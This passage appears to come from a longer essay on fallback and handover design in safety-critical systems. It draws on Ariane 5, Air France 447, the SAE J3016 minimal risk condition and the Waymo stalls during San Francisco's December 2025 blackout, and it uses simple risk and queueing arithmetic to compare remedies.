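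Two identical units protect well against random faults. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hardware failure during a flight, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in about one flight in a million. But if a flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a number that the software can't handle, both units will fail in one flight in a thousand, and adding a third won't help.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large margin. They didn't check that belief against Ariane 5's planned flight path. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 exposed it to conditions outside its designers' experience.

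The board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal" and traced it to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures, for which shutting down and switching to a backup is sensible. The programme had assumed that software was correct until someone found a fault, and the board preferred the opposite assumption. It suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* turns this into a general rule that no sensor should stop sending "best-effort data".

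That rule can be dangerous when the system has another source to turn to, because a confident wrong estimate can then be worse than no estimate. Ariane had no other source. The error also occurred in a routine that no longer mattered, so the units' other calculations were probably still good. The board described both units as healthy when they switched off.

The Boeing 777's backup is better protected because it uses different control laws from the normal controller, as in the Simplex design. Cruise's fallback was more like Ariane's, because the software chose a stopping place based on data from the same perception system that had lost track of the pedestrian. The wheel sensors could end the manoeuvre because they didn't depend on that system.

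### Does a stop in a live lane count?

SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines the minimal risk condition. Koopman quotes its description of this as a "stable stopped" condition meant "to reduce the risk of crash". The definition doesn't require the risk to be as low as possible or below any particular limit, and the standard disclaims any role in defining safety.

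Very different stops fit that description. Cruise ranked its cars' faults by how much ability the car still had to reach a minimal risk condition. With a moderate fault, the car could pull over. With a more serious one, it would slow gradually and avoid high-risk places such as junctions. If it lost its main driving system completely, it would stop quickly in its own lane and turn on its hazard lights.

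Smith has argued for four years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the definition needs a minimum standard. His examples include the Waymo cars that stopped in junctions and live lanes during the December 2025 power cut. At level 4, the automated system must handle its own fallback, while at level 3 it can rely on a person who is ready to take over. Smith argues that a car awaiting remote help belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3. The company could then no longer describe the car as able to manage without a person.

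Companies and cities already use J3016's terms when they discuss safety, so a definition that covers a car blocking a junction makes that stop sound safer than it is. This is a problem even if J3016 only classifies systems and any minimum safety standard belongs in regulation. Smith reports, with regret, that the name may change to "mitigated risk condition". The new name would describe the remaining risk more accurately, but it wouldn't exclude any of these stops.

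A more serious objection is that if stopping in a live lane puts a car below the minimum standard, designers have a reason to make it move, and the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian when it moved after the collision. Smith's comparison with a human driver answers most of this objection. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have stayed put after the collision, so a robotaxi that did the same would meet the standard. The comparison also allows for some breakdowns, since a driver whose engine dies may have to stop in the lane.

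The comparison is harder to apply when a human driver wouldn't have needed to stop. When the traffic lights at a junction are out, most drivers take turns and carry on. A robotaxi that can't judge whose turn it is may be right to wait, because driving on would be worse. Under Smith's proposal, it might still lose its level 4 classification. That seems reasonable, because its safety then depends on a person arriving in time, but it means stopping can be the car's best option and still fall below the floor.

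### When is stopping a sound default?

Designers could settle this for a particular system by comparing the risk of stopping with the risk of carrying on. Let *p* be the chance of serious harm if the system carries on after an alarm, *a* the chance of harm on the way to the fallback state, *b* the chance of harm per minute in that state, and *W* the number of minutes until help arrives. If the chances are small and the harms are equally bad, stopping is safer when

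*a* + *bW* < *p*.

Suppose driving on has a 1% chance of causing a crash, pulling over has a 0.2% chance, and waiting at the roadside adds 0.01% per minute. Stopping is safer if help arrives within 80 minutes. If the only place to stop is a live lane, where waiting adds 0.1% per minute, the limit drops to 8 minutes.

These figures have to come from situations in which an alarm has sounded. Pulling over is usually safe, but it is much less safe for a car that has just hit someone and lost track of them. If *a* rises to 2% in that situation, pulling over is worse than carrying on, however quickly help arrives. The car could also stay where it is. This avoids the risky movement and needs its own values of *b* and *W*.

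Robotaxi companies could collect much of the data by recording, for every unplanned stop, where the car came to rest, how long it stayed there, whether anything hit it and whether it blocked an ambulance. The data should include the worst days, when hundreds of cars may need help at once. Engineers can't get *p* from these records and would have to estimate it in simulation, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did with robot arms.

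Engineers can test whether a fallback is independent without predicting every cause of failure. They can cut off or corrupt each component in turn, along with all its identical copies, and check whether the fallback still works. They should also test the backup under the conditions of the real mission. Ariane 5's engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but used software in place of the real guidance units. The inquiry board found that a ground test would have exposed the fault by feeding a real unit simulated signals from the planned flight.

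For a spacecraft cruising between planets, *b* is so small that stopping is usually right even if help takes days. During orbit insertion, though, stopping can lose the mission. A robotaxi may pass from a quiet street to a busy junction within a minute, so its default has to change with the road, and its software has to choose a place to stop before it needs one.

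## Can people take over when the alarm sounds?

When a machine can't reach a safe state by itself, designers usually count on a person to step in. Even a machine that has stopped safely may need someone to get it moving again. But the person may not be ready, as in the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, or too many machines may need help at once, as in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025.

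### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigator BEA, reconstructs the crash from flight recorders that lay on the seabed for almost two years. The autopilot was flying the plane at 35,000 feet, with two copilots at the controls. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier. Ice crystals then probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

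| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | One copilot takes the controls and begins to raise the nose |
| 0:11 | The other says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1:37 | The captain returns, and the plane is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
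| 4:23 | The plane hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The copilot who was flying mostly kept raising it, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning, which at one point sounded for 54 seconds without a break.

The instruments gave the crew little help. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The plane's computers had detected a sudden fall in several measured speeds, but the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic engine control. It also displayed a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have led the pilots to fear flying too fast. The guidance bars, which show a pilot where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared several times and at times indicated a climb.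 A separate warning tone sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

The stall warning was misleading. The computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning stopped. A little over two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot lowered the nose. The readings became valid again and the warning came back, so a pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

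### Why the handover came at the worst moment

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of this problem 26 years earlier. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about factories and power stations, where operators watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining tasks are usually the hard ones, and operators get less practice for them because the machine does the easy ones.

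Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may handle it like a beginner. An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an operator has to take over suddenly, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator should be "more rather than less skilled" than average and have less to do than usual.

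On flight 447 the opposite happened. Within seconds, the blocked tubes took away the autopilot, the speed readings and the software that normally prevents a stall. The plane was in turbulent cloud at night, near the top of its safe altitude range, where the margin before a stall is small. It also began to respond differently when a pilot moved the controls sideways. The copilots had about 2,900 and 6,500 flying hours, but neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Each had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed readings, though not at that height.

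The captain returned with almost 11,000 hours of experience, but he hadn't seen the climb that caused the stall, and his colleagues couldn't explain it to him. BEA considers that this made the situation very difficult to diagnose. Even a more capable helper who arrives in the middle of an emergency may not have time to learn what has happened.

Inattention explains much less. Bainbridge cites studies in which even motivated people couldn't watch a screen effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. But the copilots had been discussing the weather and changed course to avoid it about two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, so keeping an operator alert isn't enough.

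### Most crews coped

BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, but the planes stayed within their safe limits and the crews got the autopilot back. BEA could study only events with both recordings and crew reports, so these flights and the crash can't show how often such handovers fail.

The crews also didn't cope in the way the designers had planned. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable speeds, which began with memorised settings for the plane's pitch (how far its nose points up or down) and engine thrust. BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had used it, and four didn't identify the problem. Most crews kept the plane roughly level or descended a little until the readings came back.

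That would probably have worked on flight 447 as well, at least for the first minute. BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the disconnection without the pilot's control movements. The simulated plane gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. None of the three speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute.

These figures suggest a better handover. Neither pitch nor thrust depends on the airspeed tubes, so an automatic system could hold both steady, keep the wings level and tell the crew that the speeds disagree. The pilots would have time to work out what was happening before they had to take over. The system would have to ignore the airspeed readings entirely, though. On two of the 13 flights, crews switched an autopilot back on while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

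Bainbridge recommends something similar. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, it should be automatic. An aircraft in flight can't shut down, so someone or something must stabilise it. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge thinks nobody should build the system if no reliable automatic response exists and failure would be unacceptable. With a little more time, people can use responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them.

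A handover can work if the person understands the situation and acts before the system can no longer operate safely. Suppose a driver who is reading needs 8 seconds to look up, understand the road and steer. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 240 metres in that time. If one driver in twenty needs 15 seconds, the car must either raise its alarm 450 metres before the hazard or keep itself safe for longer. The system should be designed around these slow drivers rather than the average one, because they are more likely to crash.

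Training can shorten the time a person needs to take over. The BEA recommended regular practice in flying by hand close to a stall, including at high altitude. But pilots in a simulator usually know roughly which failure is coming, so they don't experience the surprise that so badly disrupted the crew of flight 447. Bainbridge adds that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators must learn general strategies as well as fixed responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

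Standard safety planning assumes that a crew can first keep control and then diagnose the fault. BEA concluded that a profound surprise can take away both abilities at once, which it called a "common failure mode". A second pilot gives limited protection against this, for the same reason that Ariane 5's second guidance unit did. The same event surprised both pilots, and both lost track of what the plane was doing.

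### A blackout in San Francisco

Waymo's robotaxis, by contrast, have no driver, and a shared team of remote staff responds to their requests for guidance. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send the staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The company added these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that they created a backlog.

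Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the state's transport regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. A car that requests confirmation waits until it gets an answer. The first traffic signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests began to rise far above their usual number. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

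*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, based on Waymo's figures and the city's emergency records. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves up to 64 in which someone had to collect the car.

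The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Several affected emergency services directly:

- A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Firefighters sent to the burning substation had to spend time moving a Waymo out of the way.
- Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called to have it moved was still on hold at least eight minutes later.

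Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the car near Grant Avenue at 5:46 p.m. and kept sending him locations over the next three hours. Few cities could rely on texting a chief executive to get help.

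Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the cars its staff collected had parked out of the way. The city probably had many more incidents than the 42 it recorded, because its workers had more urgent things to do than write reports. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but 1,593 is the number of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

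The cars' driving ability doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Even if all 1,593 stops were at dark signals, the cars still crossed more than four signals for every stop. According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman described the episode as an "operational management failure" in handling many cars that needed help at once. But staff approved some of the 7,000 crossings, so the total doesn't show how well the cars would have done alone.

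### One event, hundreds of questions

A company that plans for ordinary days can easily hire too few people for a blackout. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help an average of 0.9 times an hour, for unrelated reasons. The company will get an average of 900 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of only 30 (the square root of 900), because high and low counts from different cars largely cancel out. The hourly total will nearly always be between 810 and 990, so staff who can handle 1,200 requests an hour seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

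Then the power fails, and all the cars start sending two-thirds more requests at the same time, for a total of 1,500 an hour. The staff can handle only 1,200 an hour, so they fall behind by 300 requests every hour. After one hour, a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits 300 ÷ 1,200 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. After two hours, the wait is 30 minutes.

The backlog also lasts longer than the event. If requests drop back to 900 after the first hour, the staff can clear only 300 of the waiting requests an hour, so they need another hour to catch up. This may help explain why the city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, although the company still had to get its cars off the streets.

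A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. If each moving car asks 1.5 times an hour, the queue levels off when 200 cars are waiting, because the other 800 then make 1,200 requests an hour. The wait settles at 10 minutes, with a fifth of the fleet stopped. But stopped cars also create work by blocking streets, prompting calls to the hotline and trapping other cars.

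Smith saw this last effect in images from the blackout, which showed some Waymo cars blocking others. Staff might have to free particular cars before the rest could move, which is hard if their software treats each car as a separate case. Smith also suspects that many companies in the industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, and that this can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

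The same event can also cut the connection between the cars and their remote helpers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks in the city. A car without a connection can't receive an answer, however many people are on duty. It isn't clear how many of the stops this caused, and Waymo blames the backlog of requests.

Software agents can cause a surge of questions too. If a cloud service fails, thousands of coding agents may stop within the same minute and ask their users what to do. The agents can usually wait, so the delay is annoying but not dangerous.

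A person in every car would remove the queue. Tesla (2026) told the regulator that its cars in San Francisco, which use driver assistance, completed every ride that day without interruption. Tesla is a rival, but its claim is plausible because each car had a human driver who could deal with a dark signal on the spot. But as Bainbridge described, a driver who rarely has to intervene may be unready when it matters. Sharing helpers across many cars keeps them in practice, but a surge of requests can overwhelm them.

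### More staff, or fewer questions

The most obvious remedy is more staff. Waymo (2026) said that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. A worldwide team copes better with a local surge than a separate team in each city would. Suppose ordinary requests keep the staff busy 75% of the time, and one city accounts for a third of those requests. That city's requests could double before the team reached its limit.

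A blackout can much more than double requests for help. The 829 cars crossed an average of more than eight dark signals each. If 1,000 cars each crossed four an hour and asked for help each time, they would make 4,000 requests an hour, more than three times what the staff in the example can clear. If a company hired enough people for that peak, most of them would be idle on ordinary days and would lose practice. Some spare capacity is sensible, but it isn't enough on its own.

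Sorting requests by urgency costs less. Suppose 10 of the 300 waiting cars are blocking ambulances or fire engines. Staff who clear 20 requests a minute could handle those 10 first in half a minute, delaying the other cars by at most that long. In a first-come, first-served queue, one of the 10 could wait 15 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors at a March 2026 hearing that it had created a system to sort requests by urgency.

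To sort the requests, though, the staff must know which cars are in the way. On the night of the blackout, the emergency dispatchers knew, but they were on hold. This had also happened in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency, and the company addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor. A separate line for emergency services, with its own staff, would let dispatchers report these cars without waiting in the main queue.

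A third approach is to answer the question once for the whole fleet. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, and its staff can mark a region as blacked out. The cars there then have more context and send fewer requests. Because one decision can replace hundreds of separate answers, this approach is the best match for a surge with a single cause.

But if the rule is wrong, every car can make the same mistake at once. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car shouldn't treat the dead light as a four-way stop. If officers were directing traffic at 1% of 7,000 crossings, a rule that removed all the checks could cause 70 mistakes. The risk is real, since Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

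A fleet-wide rule also has to fit the event, and the next event to surprise many cars at once may be different. Marking a blackout region would not have helped the cars caught in the Fourth of July jam, of which there were dozens according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). It would not have helped in the floods that followed in November either.

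A broader rule is to suspend the service, which works for many kinds of event if it's done early enough. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*), but that wasn't enough. Five days later, with more storms on the way, it stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m. Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that this pause had no set end. A company can do this for a forecast storm, but a substation fire gives no warning. Early suspensions will also do more harm if people come to depend on robotaxis to leave a disaster area.

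The remaining remedy is a fallback that needs no reply. Like AESOP's drone, a car could limit how long it waits for an answer and keep a safe option open while it waits. It might ask before it enters a junction, while it can still pull over. If no answer comes, it could either take its turn or park.

A car stopped at a junction should ask staff for confirmation only if waiting for the answer is less risky than crossing without it. Suppose the car has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm for each minute it stands there. Crossing without confirmation has a 0.5% chance, and the staff's answer would remove that risk. Asking is then safer if the answer comes in less than five minutes. The car should ask on an ordinary day, when answers take 30 seconds. With a 15-minute queue, waiting carries three times the risk of crossing, so the car should use its own judgement or move out of the way. To choose,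 it needs to know the current waiting time, which the company could send to every car.

This is the only one of the four that still works when the network is down. Something similar might have saved flight 447, where a system that held the plane steady would have given the crew time to think. A robotaxi, though, needs a minimal risk condition that is out of the way, and it can't always reach one.

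### The records that would settle it

Waymo would need to release the time of each request its cars sent on the night of the blackout, the time staff answered it, the car's location and whether the car was blocking anything. Engineers could then calculate how fast requests arrived and how fast staff cleared them, and test how much difference more staff or better sorting of requests would have made.

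They would also need to know what the staff answered and what the car would have done without a reply. If the staff approved nearly every crossing that the car was about to make anyway, the confirmations added little safety and caused most of the delay, so Waymo was right to reduce them. But if the staff often told cars to stay put, removing the checks could be dangerous. The published figures don't show which is true.

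Much of this information isn't public. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it voluntarily disclosed the number of stops but maintained that its other stoppage records are confidential, so the city can't see where each stop happened or how long it lasted. SFCTA reports that in March the company also declined to tell supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet, although it had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

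Waymo reasonably argues that a raw count of stops is a poor measure of the effect on traffic, since nobody can tell without expert review whether a car really needed help. That is a reason to release the durations and locations of the stops, which would distinguish a car parked at the kerb from one blocking a fire engine. The city has asked to review the records with Waymo. It also wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current proceeding should address.

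A company could gather some of the missing evidence through an exercise, without waiting for another disaster. On a quiet night, it could send its staff simulated requests from 800 cars, cut off some of the connections, and have dispatchers call the hotline about a blocked ambulance. Both the longest waits and the average wait would be useful to measure.

For a single operator, the equivalent test is an unexpected failure. Airlines could add unannounced faults to simulator sessions and record how long crews take to stabilise the plane and identify the problem. They could also collect data on every unexpected autopilot disconnection on real flights, including the many that end well. BEA had usable records of only 13 such flights, too few to estimate how often a trained crew fails to take over.
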